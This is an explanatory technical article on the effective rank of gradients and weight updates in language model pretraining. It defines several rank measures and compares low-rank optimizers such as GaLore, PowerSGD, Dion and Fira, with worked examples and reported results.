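# Effective Rank of Weight Updates During Language Model Pretraining and What It Shows About Low-Rank Optimizers

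## What effective rank measures and which matrices it is measured on

During pretraining, the first and longest stage of making a language model, an optimizer adjusts the model's weights after every batch of text so that the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) a little better. Most of the weights sit in matrices, and the update to each matrix is itself a matrix of the same shape. The effective rank of an update estimates how many independent directions that matrix really uses. Storing, transforming and sending such matrices takes up a good part of a training run's memory and network traffic, and a matrix with few directions can be described with far fewer numbers. Low-rank optimizers therefore keep, apply or send only a limited number of directions, called the working rank, and some change that number during training.

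Researchers study how the effective rank of the updates changes during pretraining, how to set the working rank, and whether limiting the rank gives worse results than the full-rank baseline, which is the same training run with no limit. The answers depend considerably on how one defines rank and which matrix one measures.

### A matrix as a list of directions

A weight matrix W turns a vector x, the input to one part of the network, into another vector Wx. A transformer, the design behind current language models, has several such matrices in every layer. Attention matrices help move information between token positions, and feed-forward matrices process each position separately. A block here is one such matrix, which the optimizer treats separately. Training computes a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the batch. The gradient of a block is a matrix that contains,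 for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix A into a sum:

A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σₙuₙvₙᵀ

where n is the smaller of the matrix's two side lengths. Each term is one direction. It pairs an input pattern vₖ with an output pattern uₖ, both of length one, and has a strength σₖ, the singular value, which is never negative. An input along vₖ comes out along uₖ, stretched by σₖ. The input patterns are all perpendicular to each other, as are the output patterns, and by convention the strongest direction comes first. The full list of strengths is the matrix's spectrum.

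The ordinary rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. This count is nearly useless for measured matrices, because a singular value of 10⁻¹⁰ adds as much to it as a singular value of 10, and a little noise makes nearly any matrix full-rank.

### Three ways to count

Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a smoother count in 2007. They worked in signal processing and wanted a real-valued stand-in for rank that a numerical method could minimize. Their recipe divides each strength by the sum of all of them, which gives shares pₖ = σₖ / (σ₁ + … + σₙ), and then takes

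effective rank = exp(−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)).

The expression inside the exponential is the Shannon entropy of the shares, which measures how evenly they are spread. The exponential converts this entropy into a count, so if k strengths are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is exactly k. The effective rank always lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and multiplying the matrix by a nonzero constant doesn't change it. Roy and Vetterli give the example of two strongly correlated random variables, whose covariance matrix has rank two but an effective rank only slightly above one, because almost all the variation lies along one line.

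Stable rank is the sum of squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength:

stable rank = (σ₁² + … + σₙ²) / σ₁².

Rudelson and Vershynin called this ratio the "numerical rank" in *Sampling from large matrices*. The textbook *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) notes that it never exceeds the ordinary rank and varies continuously with the matrix. It also takes less computation than effective rank, which requires the full decomposition. The sum of squared singular values equals the sum of squared entries, so only the largest singular value has to be computed.

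Energy rank depends on a chosen share c, such as 90%. It is the smallest k for which

σ₁² + … + σₖ² ≥ c · (σ₁² + … + σₙ²).

This measure is the closest to what a low-rank optimizer does, because the squared error from keeping only the k strongest directions equals the sum of the squared strengths of the dropped directions (the spectral tail).

Another example is a matrix with 100 singular values, one equal to 10 and 99 equal to 1. They sum to 109, so the largest has a share of 10/109 and each of the others 1/109. The entropy of these shares is about 4.48, which gives an effective rank of about 88. The squares sum to 199, and dividing by the largest square, 100, gives a stable rank of 1.99. The strongest direction alone holds 100/199 of the energy, a little over half, so the 50% energy rank is 1. Reaching 90% requires 179.1 out of 199, which takes the strongest direction and 80 weak ones,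 so the 90% energy rank is 81.

| Measure | One strength of 10, 99 of 1 | 100 strengths of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rank | 100 | 100 |
| Effective rank | about 88 | 100 |
| Stable rank | about 2 | 100 |
| 50% energy rank | 1 | 50 |
| 90% energy rank | 81 | 90 |

The first matrix is very low-rank by stable rank and nearly full-rank by effective rank, and both results are correct. Stable rank compares every direction with the strongest one using squared strengths, which turns a lead of 10 to 1 into 100 to 1. Effective rank uses the unsquared strengths, so the many weak directions count for more. Stable rank can never exceed effective rank, so whenever the two differ, effective rank is higher. Energy ranks are perhaps the most informative measure for an optimizer limited to a small number of directions. One direction captures half of this matrix's energy, and capturing the next 40% takes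 80 more.

A reported effective rank means little without its formula. kexue.fm's *Effective Rank of a Matrix*, a blog post that compares these measures, points out that researchers have not agreed on one definition, and some use the term for stable rank or for an energy threshold. Even the entropy formula has two common versions. The work on Moonlight, a language model trained with the Muon optimizer, used the version with squared strengths, which gives about 20 instead of 88 on the matrix above. The post also suggests that the entropy measure should be close to a simpler ratio, the sum of the strengths divided by the largest. That ratio is 10.9 for this matrix, so the two measures can differ widely when a spectrum has a long flat floor.

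### AdamW and Muon

The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. Most optimizers first smooth the gradients over time in a momentum buffer M. At each step, the optimizer replaces M with μM + G, where G is the new gradient and μ is slightly below one. With μ = 0.9, the buffer reflects roughly the last ten batches. The applied update is the matrix that the optimizer adds to the weights after any processing of the gradient or momentum.

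AdamW is still the reference optimizer for most language-model training, according to the survey *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026). For each weight, it keeps two running averages, m of the gradient and v of the squared gradient. It corrects both for having started at zero, then moves the weight by −η · m / (√v + ε), where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A separate term, weight decay, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Dividing by √v gives each weight its own step size, so a weight with persistently small gradients still moves. AdamW does not use the matrix structure of the weights. At 32-bit precision, its two averages take up about 8 GB of memory per billion parameters.

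*Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Muon optimizer for the hidden layers of a network. Muon works on the whole matrix at once. In principle, it takes the SVD of the momentum buffer, keeps all the directions and sets every nonzero strength to one, which gives an orthogonalized update. An exact SVD at every step would be too slow, so Muon approximates it with about five rounds of Newton–Schulz iteration. *Dion3* (Amsel, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that each round replaces the matrix X by aX + bXXᵀX + c(XXᵀ)²X. This changes every strength σ to aσ + bσ³ + cσ⁵ and leaves the directions alone, and suitable coefficients push all the strengths towards one. *Denoise First, Orthogonalize Later* (2026) found that Muon does worse in pretraining without momentum, when it orthogonalizes the raw gradient.

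*MeqMuon* (2026) describes the weight decay and rescaling that large runs add to Muon. The squared entries of an orthogonalized matrix with n strengths of one sum to n, so its typical entry is one divided by the square root of the longer side. Multiplying by that square root removes the dependence on shape, and a further constant brings the update to about the size of AdamW's. Muon reaches a given loss in fewer steps than AdamW, though each step takes more computation. *MUSEC* (Liu, Wang and Luo, 2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models trained with Muon. It also attributes Muon's bouts of instability to the flattening, since a direction barely present in the momentum receives as large a step as the dominant one.

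### Why the matrices differ in rank

Gurung and Campbell (2026), in *Bi-Phase Training*, explain that a batch of B examples gives a gradient of rank at most B, because each example contributes the product of one column vector and one row vector, which has rank one. In a language model every token position contributes such a product, so at that scale the bound no longer limits the rank. Goyal and Ramkumar (2026), in *Spectrally Targeted Muon*, trained a small transformer with 768-dimensional embeddings on 0.80 billion tokens in 1,530 steps, or about half a million tokens per step. That is more than enough products for a full-rank gradient, yet the effective rank of the gradient, averaged over the matrices, stayed below about 280 for most of the run. When pretraining gradients look low-rank, the cause is therefore uneven strength across directions rather than a shortage of examples.

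Gurung and Campbell's bound on the rank of the momentum buffer grows with time, reaching tB after t steps. The effective rank of a sum of two matrices can exceed the sum of their effective ranks. Roy and Vetterli proved that this cannot happen for positive semidefinite matrices, such as covariance matrices, and left the general case open. Gradients are not in that class. Suppose two diagonal matrices each have 99 entries of 1, and the remaining entry is 1,000 in one and −1,000 in the other. Each has an effective rank of about 2. When they are added, the large entries cancel and 99 equal entries remain, so the effective rank is 99. Something similar can happen in training when the dominant direction of the gradient flips sign from step to step while weaker ones persist. Momentum can also lower the effective rank by averaging away noise that differs between batches.

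The optimizer can change the rank when it turns the gradient into an update. Under plain SGD the update is a multiple of the gradient, so it has the same rank on every measure. AdamW also divides each entry by a different number. In a rank-one matrix every row is a multiple of every other row, and this division generally destroys that proportion. The first step is an exception, because m/√v then reduces to the sign of each entry, and the sign pattern of a rank-one matrix still has rank one. Li, Ju and Voigt (2026), in *Train High, Ship Low*, conclude that even a stream of rank-one gradients will in general give AdamW updates of full rank. Gurung and Campbell saw the same tendency in a three-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. A single AdamW-type step produced a high-rank change at every batch size they tried, while the rank of an SGD step tracked the batch size.

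*How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (Stupariu and Manolache, 2026) reports that Muon was motivated by Jordan and colleagues' observation that the updates of Adam and of SGD with momentum are often nearly low-rank. This observation does not contradict Gurung and Campbell's results, which concern ordinary rank, because a matrix can have full ordinary rank even when a few of its singular values are much larger than the rest.

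Muon's update is nearly full-rank by construction, whatever the gradient looked like. Goyal and Ramkumar describe the singular values left by the standard, fast version of Newton–Schulz as spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. Such a spectrum has an effective rank of about 96% of the maximum, but a stable rank of only about 48%. A plot of stable rank could therefore suggest that a Muon update uses only half of the available directions, when the low value is just a result of approximate orthogonalization.

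The last matrix is the accumulated change, Wₜ − W₀, from the initial weights to the weights after t steps. Its rank can be higher or lower than that of the single steps. A hundred rank-one steps along a hundred perpendicular directions add up to a matrix of rank 100. *ReLoRA* (2023) adds up low-rank changes in this way. It extends LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. ReLoRA periodically merges that product into the weights and starts a new one. In models of 350 million parameters, most singular values of the change that LoRA learned were zero, whereas the spectrum under ReLoRA resembled that of full-rank training.

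Conversely, full-rank steps can add up to a total update with low stable rank. Suppose an orthogonalized update has strength 1 in the same 100 directions for 100 steps, with a constant sign along one direction and random signs along the other 99. The total reaches 100 along the steady direction and a magnitude of about 10 along each of the others. This is roughly the spectrum of the worked example, with a stable rank near 2.

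Measurements differ on whether accumulated weight changes are low-rank. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) continued pretraining Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of code, with no rank limit. In one 4,096 × 4,096 attention matrix, the change had a spectrum similar to that of the weights, which needed about half of all directions to capture 90% of the energy. Across the model, the rank needed to capture 90% of the change's energy was already 10 to 100 times typical LoRA ranks at 0.25 billion tokens, and it rose with more data. *InRank* (2023), however, reports that accumulated changes follow a low-rank path across a range of architectures and learning algorithms.

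The high energy rank in the Llama result may reflect accumulated noise as much as extensive learning. A square matrix of pure Gaussian noise also needs about 51% of its directions for 90% of the energy, and the paper found that adding weak noise to a weight matrix gives similar spectra. The paper also notes that low-rank solutions might exist that ordinary training does not typically find. In pretraining from scratch, weight decay is a further complication because it shrinks the random starting matrix W₀, so Wₜ − W₀ contains a multiple of W₀, which is high-rank before the model has learned anything. None of the three rank measures depends on the size of the update, so *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which tracks the stable rank of accumulated changes, also reports their overall magnitude to rule out that a low value comes from weights that have hardly moved.

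### What devices exchange

Large models train on many devices at once, and the way the work is divided determines which matrices the devices send over the network. In data-parallel training, every device holds a full copy of the model and computes gradients on its own part of the batch. Before the optimizer step, the devices average these gradients in an all-reduce so that every copy makes the same update. Without compression, they send a full-size gradient for every block.

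Sharded training splits up the copies to save memory. Ranganath describes the stages of ZeRO, a widely used scheme. The first stage divides the optimizer's state (such as AdamW's two averages) among the devices, the second also divides the gradients, and the third also divides the weights, so devices have to fetch the missing pieces of a weight matrix whenever they compute with it. AdamW works well with sharding because it treats each weight separately, so a device can update its own piece alone. Amsel and colleagues explain that Muon's orthogonalization needs the whole matrix, so the devices must first gather its pieces, which adds traffic that AdamW does not have.

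The choice of matrix also affects compression. Li and colleagues study a system in which one machine trains LoRA adapters and keeps many remote copies up to date. In their simulation of AdamW on synthetic rank-one gradients, keeping the single strongest direction preserved all of the gradient but only 20–40% of the applied update. Their system therefore sends compressed gradients, and each receiver runs the optimizer itself. Pretraining gradients are far from rank one, so compressing gradients instead of updates may have a much smaller advantage there.

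## How low-rank optimizers compress a weight update

A low-rank optimizer stores or sends an m × n matrix as the product of two thin ones, of shapes m × r and r × n, where r is the working rank. The thin matrices hold (m + n)r numbers instead of mn. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with r = 256, that is 2.1 million instead of 16.8 million. Low-rank optimizers differ in which matrix they compress, how they find the r directions, and what they do with the part of the matrix outside those directions. GaLore, PowerSGD and Dion keep r fixed for the whole run.

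### GaLore

AdamW's two running averages are each as large as the weight matrix itself. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GaLore*, shrink them by running Adam on a projected gradient. For a block W with m ≤ n, a training step goes as follows:

1. Every T steps, compute the SVD of the current gradient G (m × n) and put its r strongest output patterns into the columns of P (m × r). At all other steps, reuse the old P.
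2. Project the gradient: R = PᵀG (r × n).
3. Run Adam on R instead of G, with both running averages now r × n, to get N (r × n).
4. Project back and apply: W ← W − ηαPN (m × n).

Each row of R is the gradient's component along one chosen direction, so Adam sets a step size for each entry of R instead of each weight. The applied update PN has rank at most r. When m is larger than n, GaLore projects from the other side. Zhao and colleagues set T to 200 and the constant α to 0.25.

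For an m × n weight block and rank r, GaLore stores mr + 2nr numbers in optimizer memory, while Adam stores 2mn. For a square block with r at a quarter of the width, this is 37.5% of Adam's memory, and the saving disappears once r reaches two thirds of the width. Data-parallel devices still have to average full-size matrices over the network, at least whenever the projection is refreshed, because the SVD needs the full gradient.

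Zhao and colleagues tested GaLore on models with the LLaMA architecture and 130 million to 1 billion parameters, using ranks of a quarter to a third of the width. They trained on C4, a cleaned collection of web text, and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token (lower is better). At 1 billion parameters, GaLore reached 15.64 and full-rank Adam reached 15.56. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with 8-bit optimizer states. After 19.7 billion tokens, GaLore reached 14.65 and Adam reached 14.61, each in a single untuned run.

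Without refreshes, the weights could change only along the r directions of the first P. Each period between refreshes adds a change of rank r, so the sum can reach full rank, much as in ReLoRA. *GaLore 2* (2025) warns that the loss is likely to stop falling if an optimizer stays too long in one subspace. Very frequent refreshes also cause trouble, because Adam's averages describe the old directions and no longer match the incoming gradient after a switch. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Fira*, saw the training loss spike at multiples of T and blamed this mismatch. Zhao and colleagues found little difference between values of T from 50 to 1,000.

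### PowerSGD

*PowerSGD* (Vogels, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2019) addresses a different bottleneck, the time that data-parallel devices spend averaging gradients. The method needs new directions at every step, and computing them with an SVD would be far too slow. In the paper's setup, the SVD of a gradient took 673 milliseconds, while a whole rank-2 PowerSGD step took 105 milliseconds, including communication between 16 workers.

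Each device w has its own gradient G_w and a stored error E_w (both m × n). All devices share a matrix Q (n × r), which starts out random.

1. Add the stored error to the gradient: B_w = G_w + E_w (m × n).
2. Compute B_wQ (m × r) and average it over the devices. Make its columns perpendicular and of length one, which gives P (m × r).
3. Compute B_wᵀP (n × r) and average it over the devices, which gives the new Q (n × r).
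4. On every device, rebuild D = PQᵀ (m × n) and store what it misses: E_w = B_w − D.
5. Update the momentum buffer, M ← μM + D, and the weights, W ← W − η(D + M).

Steps 2 and 3 are one round of power iteration. Multiplying by B and then by Bᵀ stretches the part of Q along the input pattern vₖ by σₖ². A direction twice as strong as another therefore grows four times as much per round, and after enough rounds Q spans the r strongest directions. Making the columns of P perpendicular keeps them from all converging to the strongest direction. PowerSGD can use only one round per step because it starts from the previous step's Q (a warm start), so the effect of the rounds accumulates over the run as long as the leading directions change slowly. In an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 at rank 2, the warm start gave 94.4% accuracy, the same as the exact best rank-2 approximation, compared with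 94.0% for a fresh random Q at each step.

The averaging works because every operation on B_w is a matrix multiplication, so the average of the products B_wQ equals the product of the average B_w and Q. The devices can therefore all-reduce the thin matrices and get the same P and Q that one machine would have computed from the whole batch. If each device ran its own SVD, the devices would get different sets of directions, which they could not simply add.

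PowerSGD limits the rank of what the devices send. The applied update can have a higher rank, because the momentum buffer adds up many different D matrices. Vogels and colleagues mostly used ranks of 1 to 4, on a convolutional network and an LSTM (an older type of language model), so their results are little evidence of the ranks that transformers need.

### Error feedback

If an optimizer keeps only the strongest directions at each step and discards the rest, a direction that always falls below the cutoff never reaches the weights, even if it points the same way every time. PowerSGD prevents this with error feedback, which it stores in E_w.

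Suppose the gradient has strength 5 along direction a and strength 2 along direction b at every step, and the working rank is 1.

| Step | Along a, with stored error | Along b, with stored error | Sent | Stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 along a | 2 along b |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 along a | 4 along b |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 along b | 5 along a |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 10 along a | 2 along b |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 along a | 4 along b |
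| 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 along b | 5 along a |

After six steps, the gradients have supplied 30 along a and 12 along b. The optimizer has sent 25 and 12, and the remaining 5 along a is still stored. Without error feedback, it would have sent 30 along a and nothing along b. If the gradient along b had flipped sign at random, the stored amounts would have partly cancelled, and the optimizer would typically have taken much longer to send anything along b. Error feedback thus favors weak but persistent directions over noise of the same strength. The drawback is delay, since part of each update comes from gradients computed at earlier weights.

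Vogels and colleagues also tried a compressor that needs no stored error. It projects the gradient onto random directions so that the result is correct on average. At rank 2 it reached 75.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against PowerSGD's 94.4%. The two methods also choose their directions differently, so we can't attribute the whole difference to error feedback.

PowerSGD stores the error as a full m × n matrix on every device. Together with the momentum buffer, this brings its memory use to about the level of AdamW's. An error buffer would also eliminate most of GaLore's memory savings. For a square block at a quarter of full rank, it would raise the optimizer's memory from 37.5% of Adam's to 87.5%.

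### Dion

Ahn, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Dion*, combine PowerSGD's warm-started power iteration with an update in the style of Muon, and they keep the error inside the momentum buffer. On a single device, with M (m × n) starting at zero and Q (n × r) at random values, each step is:

1. Add the gradient to the buffer: B = M + G (m × n).
2. Compute BQ and make its columns perpendicular and of length one, which gives P (m × r).
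3. Compute R = BᵀP (n × r). The product PRᵀ now approximates B.
4. Update the buffer: M ← B − (1 − μ)PRᵀ (m × n).
5. Scale every column of R to length one, which gives the new Q (n × r).
6. Apply the update: W ← W − η√(m/n)PQᵀ (m × n).

Step 5 scales the columns of R to length one, so the applied update has r directions of roughly equal strength. Its effective rank is therefore close to r by design, whatever the spectrum of the momentum. The strengths aren't exactly equal because scaling the columns doesn't make them perpendicular. A later variant, Orth-Dion, corrects this.

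Step 4 provides the error feedback. Ordinary momentum shrinks the whole buffer by the factor μ at each step, whereas Dion shrinks only the part it has just used. With the gradients from the example above, μ = 0.95 and a working rank of 1, the strengths along a and b under ordinary momentum level off at 100 and 40, and b is never used. In Dion's buffer, b grows by 2 at every step without decay and overtakes a at step 46. From then on Dion switches between the two, and in the long run it uses b in about two steps out of seven, which is b's share of the gradient's total strength. (This assumes that Dion always finds the strongest direction. Power iteration from the previous Q would take somewhat longer to switch.) Each update moves the weights by the same distance, since Dion ignores strengths. A residue in Dion therefore affects how often a direction is used, while in PowerSGD it also affects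 how far the weights move.

Ahn and colleagues tested the two borrowed components, power iteration and error feedback, in models of 120 million parameters. At each step, one round of power iteration did about as well as a full SVD. When the rank fell from half to a quarter of the width, the loss held steady with error feedback but got much worse without it.

In data-parallel training with Dion, each device keeps its own momentum buffer, built from its own gradients, so the buffers diverge. The weights still change exactly as they would with one shared buffer, because Dion uses the buffer only through the products BQ and BᵀP, which the devices average. The devices never exchange a full gradient for these blocks. Dion also suits sharded training better than Muon does, because it orthogonalizes only an m × r matrix and no device needs to assemble the full matrix.

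The table compares the three designs with AdamW. The examples in brackets are for a 4,096 × 4,096 block with r = 256, in millions of numbers.

| | AdamW | GaLore | PowerSGD | Dion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix it compresses | none | gradient | gradient plus stored error | momentum plus gradient |
| New directions | – | every 200 steps | every step | every step |
| Optimizer memory | 2mn (33.6) | mr + 2nr (3.1) | 2mn + nr (34.6) | mn + nr (17.8) |
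| Data-parallel averaging per step | mn (16.8) | mn (16.8) | (m + n)r (2.1) | (m + n)r (2.1) |

Dion needs about half of AdamW's memory at this rank, but most of that saving comes from keeping one full-size buffer, like Muon, where AdamW keeps two. Dion's low rank helps by reducing communication, and only if r is small enough. For a square block at half of full rank, the thin factors together hold as many numbers as the full gradient.

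### The frozen subspace

GaLore has no error feedback, so it depends on P continuing to change, but in many blocks P changes more slowly as training goes on. In *Q-GaLore*, Zhang, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024) compared successive projection matrices every 250 steps while pretraining a 130-million-parameter model. In some layers, the cosine similarity between them came close to 1 early on and stayed there. Other layers were stable only for a while, and some kept changing until the end. *Q-GaLore* therefore doubles a block's refresh interval when the similarity stays above a threshold such as 40%. This cut the number of SVDs by more than 60% with nearly the same performance. The savings matter because refreshing all the blocks of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about ten minutes.

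Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Frozen Subspace*, see the same behavior as a defect. If P barely changes, successive periods push the weights along much the same directions, and the total change has trouble reaching a high rank. They measured the overlap of two subspaces, given by matrices U and V with r perpendicular columns of length one, as

overlap = (‖Uᵀv₁‖² + ‖Uᵀv₂‖² + … + ‖Uᵀvᵣ‖²) / r,

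where vᵢ is the i-th column of V. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Unlike a column-by-column cosine, it doesn't depend on the order or sign of the columns.

In a 60-million-parameter model with r = 128, they compared each subspace with the one 200 steps earlier. In every type of layer, the overlap started low, rose steeply, and then settled, with plotted averages from roughly 0.4 to 0.7. It was highest in the gate and up projections, two of the feed-forward matrices. Two random subspaces would overlap by r divided by the number of dimensions, or about 0.25 judging by the roughly 500 singular values in the paper's plots. The subspaces are much more alike than chance would make them, but "frozen" is a strong word when even an average overlap of 0.7 leaves 30% of the new subspace outside the old one.

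The accumulated weight change is more direct evidence that repeatedly choosing similar subspaces matters. GaLore refreshed its subspace about ten times between steps 28,000 and 30,000, enough to cover every direction of these blocks if the subspaces had been different. But the weight change over those steps had a more uneven spectrum than when the optimizer chose more varied directions.

### Sampling the directions

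*Breaking the Frozen Subspace* proposes a remedy, SARA, which chooses the directions partly at random. SARA still computes the SVD at each refresh, but then draws r singular directions without replacement, with probabilities proportional to their singular values. These probabilities are the same shares pₖ whose entropy defines effective rank, so sampling is nearly uniform when the gradient's effective rank is high and mostly returns the leading directions when it is low. SARA then sorts the drawn directions by singular value so that they line up better with Adam's existing averages. The extra computation takes about 0.0005 seconds for a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, compared with 0.34 seconds for the SVD.

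SARA's sampling can leave out the strongest direction. In the earlier example of a matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 of 1, the strong direction holds about half of the gradient's energy. With a working rank of 10, GaLore would always include that direction, while SARA would include it in about 63% of periods and each weak direction in about 9%.

The tradeoff seems worthwhile. SARA closed 27% of the perplexity gap between GaLore and full-rank Adam at 60 million parameters, 42% at 130 million and 35% at 350 million. At 1.1 billion parameters, its perplexity was 15.36, against 15.47 for plain GaLore and 15.90 for full-rank Adam. The Adam baseline at this size looks weak, because the full-rank runs above 60 million parameters all used a learning rate of 0.001. When Zhao and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each method, Adam did slightly better than GaLore at about this size.

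Projecting onto completely random directions, as GoLore does, did not help in the same tests. At 60 million parameters, GoLore reached 31.61, about the same as GaLore's 31.50 and worse than SARA's 30.47. Some information about the strength of each direction is evidently useful, but the directions need not be exact. *Q-GaLore* stored P with only 4 bits per entry, with little effect on the loss.

### Noise and GUM

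GaLore uses an SVD to keep the strongest directions of a gradient, but these can be the wrong ones. In *Subspace Optimization for Large Language Models with Convergence Guarantees*, He, Li and colleagues (2024) point out that a batch gradient is the sum of the true gradient and noise. Early in training the true gradient dominates, and the SVD finds it. Near a minimum the true gradient fades while the noise remains, so the SVD may select only noise. They introduced GoLore for this reason, and they recommend switching from GaLore to GoLore only for the last phase of training.

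*Unbiased Gradient Low-Rank Projection* (Pan, Luo and colleagues, 2025) adapts a counterexample from He and colleagues for use with Muon. The weights form a 20 × 20 matrix, and the loss depends only on its first 8 rows. The noise affects only the last 12 rows, where it has 12 equally strong directions and is scaled by a factor of 100. GaLore with a working rank of 12 selects only noise directions, so it updates only rows that have no influence on the loss. It failed to converge, while full-rank Muon converged. Error feedback should eventually recover the true gradient, because its residue would grow until it exceeded the noise, but this would require the full-size buffer that GaLore was built to avoid.

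Pan and colleagues' own solution, GUM, lets a few blocks at a time work on what GaLore discards. At the start of each period, GUM computes P as GaLore does and restarts the momentum. It then assigns each block at random to one of two modes for the whole period:

- With probability 1 − q, the block accumulates PᵀG / (1 − q) in a small r × n buffer, orthogonalizes the buffer and projects the result back with P.
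- With probability q, the block accumulates (G − PPᵀG) / q in a full m × n buffer and orthogonalizes that.

The two inputs, weighted by their probabilities, add up to PPᵀG + (G − PPᵀG) = G, so the gradient that enters the momentum is correct on average. Blocks in the second mode need more memory, so GUM uses a smaller r to compensate. On the counterexample, GUM with rank 2 and q = 0.5 came about as close to the minimum as full-rank Muon.

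The claim that GUM is unbiased applies to this input, not to the applied update. Because orthogonalization ignores a matrix's overall scale and GUM restarts the momentum whenever a block can change mode, the factors 1/q and 1/(1 − q) cancel out of the applied update. In practice, it probably matters more that every block regularly gets updates in directions that GaLore would never use.

Pan and colleagues pretrained models with different optimizers and compared their average accuracy on seven commonsense tests. GUM beat GaLore by 0.7 percentage points at 60 million parameters, 1.1 at 130 million and 0.8 at 350 million. It also beat AdamW at all three sizes, though some of that lead may come from Muon, on which GUM is based. At 350 million parameters, full-rank Muon scored 38.18% and GUM 37.42%. These measurements are fairly weak because models this small are close to guessing on several of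 the tests. All of them scored about 50% on WinoGrande, for example, which offers two choices per question. Differences of under a point could therefore easily be noise.

### Fira

Fira uses the part of the gradient outside the subspace at every step and in every block. It splits the gradient G into PR, which GaLore keeps, and the remainder G − PR. According to Chen and colleagues, adding the remainder directly to GaLore's update barely helped, because this applies plain SGD to the remainder and Adam to the rest. Keeping Adam's averages for the remainder would use up all the memory that GaLore saves.

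Fira therefore borrows its step sizes from the small space. For each column i, it measures how much Adam has rescaled the projected gradient, and it applies the same factor to the remainder:

Sᵢ = (‖Nᵢ‖ / ‖Rᵢ‖) · (G − PR)ᵢ

The update becomes W ← W − ηα(PN + S). Chen and colleagues justify borrowing Adam's rescaling factors by observing that their averages put the weight matrices in nearly the same order in low-rank and full-rank training. A limiter prevents loss spikes by stopping the size of S from growing by more than 1% per step. The only extra state is one number per block.

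Fira's performance depends heavily on the rescaling. At 60 million parameters, the full method reached a perplexity of 31.06. Removing the rescaling raised this to 37.06, while removing the limiter raised it to 32.22. Using a single scaling factor for the whole matrix, instead of one per column, gave 31.52. Fira also stayed close to full-rank training at a working rank of 4, where GaLore did much worse.

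In Fira, only Adam's averages are low-rank. The applied update generally has high rank because S does, so Fira's tolerance of very low ranks doesn't mean that a few directions are enough for the weights. Its results suggest that Adam needs detailed statistics for only a few directions, provided that the others still contribute to the update. Fira needs the full gradient at every step, so it doesn't reduce communication the way PowerSGD and Dion do.

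Chen and colleagues report that Fira beats full-rank Adam at every size from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, but they took the Adam results from Zhao and colleagues' paper. *Breaking the Frozen Subspace* ran all the methods anew, with these perplexities on C4:

| | 60M | 130M | 350M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-rank Adam | 27.71 | 23.27 | 18.21 |
| GaLore | 31.50 | 24.88 | 19.68 |
| GaLore with SARA | 30.47 | 24.21 | 19.16 |
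| Fira | 28.42 | 22.37 | 17.35 |
| Fira with SARA | 28.12 | 22.22 | 17.25 |

With about a third more training data and a learning rate of 0.0025, Adam reached a perplexity of 27.71 at 60 million parameters here, compared with 34.06 in the older paper. Fira's advantage over Adam disappeared at that size, and GaLore's gap to Adam grew from 0.8 to 3.8. Fira still beat Adam at the two larger sizes, where Adam ran at a lower learning rate of 0.001.

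## What theory predicts about gradient rank and what convergence proofs require

A low-rank optimizer loses little if the gradient has only a few strong directions. Zhao and colleagues argue that gradients reach this state on their own during training. Refael, Svirsky and colleagues (2024) go further in *AdaRankGrad*, concluding that the gradient approaches rank one, so they lower the working rank over time. Other proofs give conditions under which a particular optimizer, such as GaLore or Dion, brings the gradient to zero, but pretraining violates most of these conditions.

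### Why gradients might lose rank

Suppose a single linear layer turns an input x into Wx, and training minimizes the squared error ½‖y − Wx‖². The downhill direction (minus the gradient, which has the same singular values) is

G = (y − Wx)xᵀ = yxᵀ − Wxxᵀ.

One part doesn't depend on W and the other is linear in W. Zhao and colleagues proved that the same structure appears in a larger class of "reversible" networks. In these, each layer's output equals some matrix times its input, and the gradient travels back through the transpose of that matrix. Linear layers without bias and ReLU activations qualify, as do residual connections around them. For a batch of N examples, the downhill direction of one block is

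G = (1/N) Σ (Aᵢ − BᵢWCᵢ).

Here Cᵢ = fᵢfᵢᵀ, where fᵢ is the layer's input, and Bᵢ = JᵢᵀJᵢ, where Jᵢ is the matrix that maps the layer's output to the network's output.

Now suppose that A, B and C stay fixed while plain gradient descent trains the block, W ← W + ηG. Putting the new weights into the formula gives

new G = G − (η/N) Σ BᵢGCᵢ.

Any matrix can be split into components, each of which the operation (1/N) Σ Bᵢ(·)Cᵢ multiplies by its eigenvalue λ ≥ 0. Each training step with learning rate η therefore multiplies each component of the gradient by 1 − ηλ. Components with large eigenvalues, along which the loss curves steeply, shrink fastest.

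For example, a gradient might have ten directions, all starting at strength 1, where one has λ = 0.1 and the other nine have λ = 1. With η = 0.1, the slow direction keeps 99% of its strength at each step and the fast ones keep 90%.

| Step | Slow direction | Each fast direction | Stable rank | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 2.3 | 9.4 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 7.0 |
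| 50 | 0.61 | 0.005 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

After 20 steps the stable rank is almost 1, but the effective rank is still 7. The theorem is about stable rank, so even where it applies, it may imply little about effective rank until much later.

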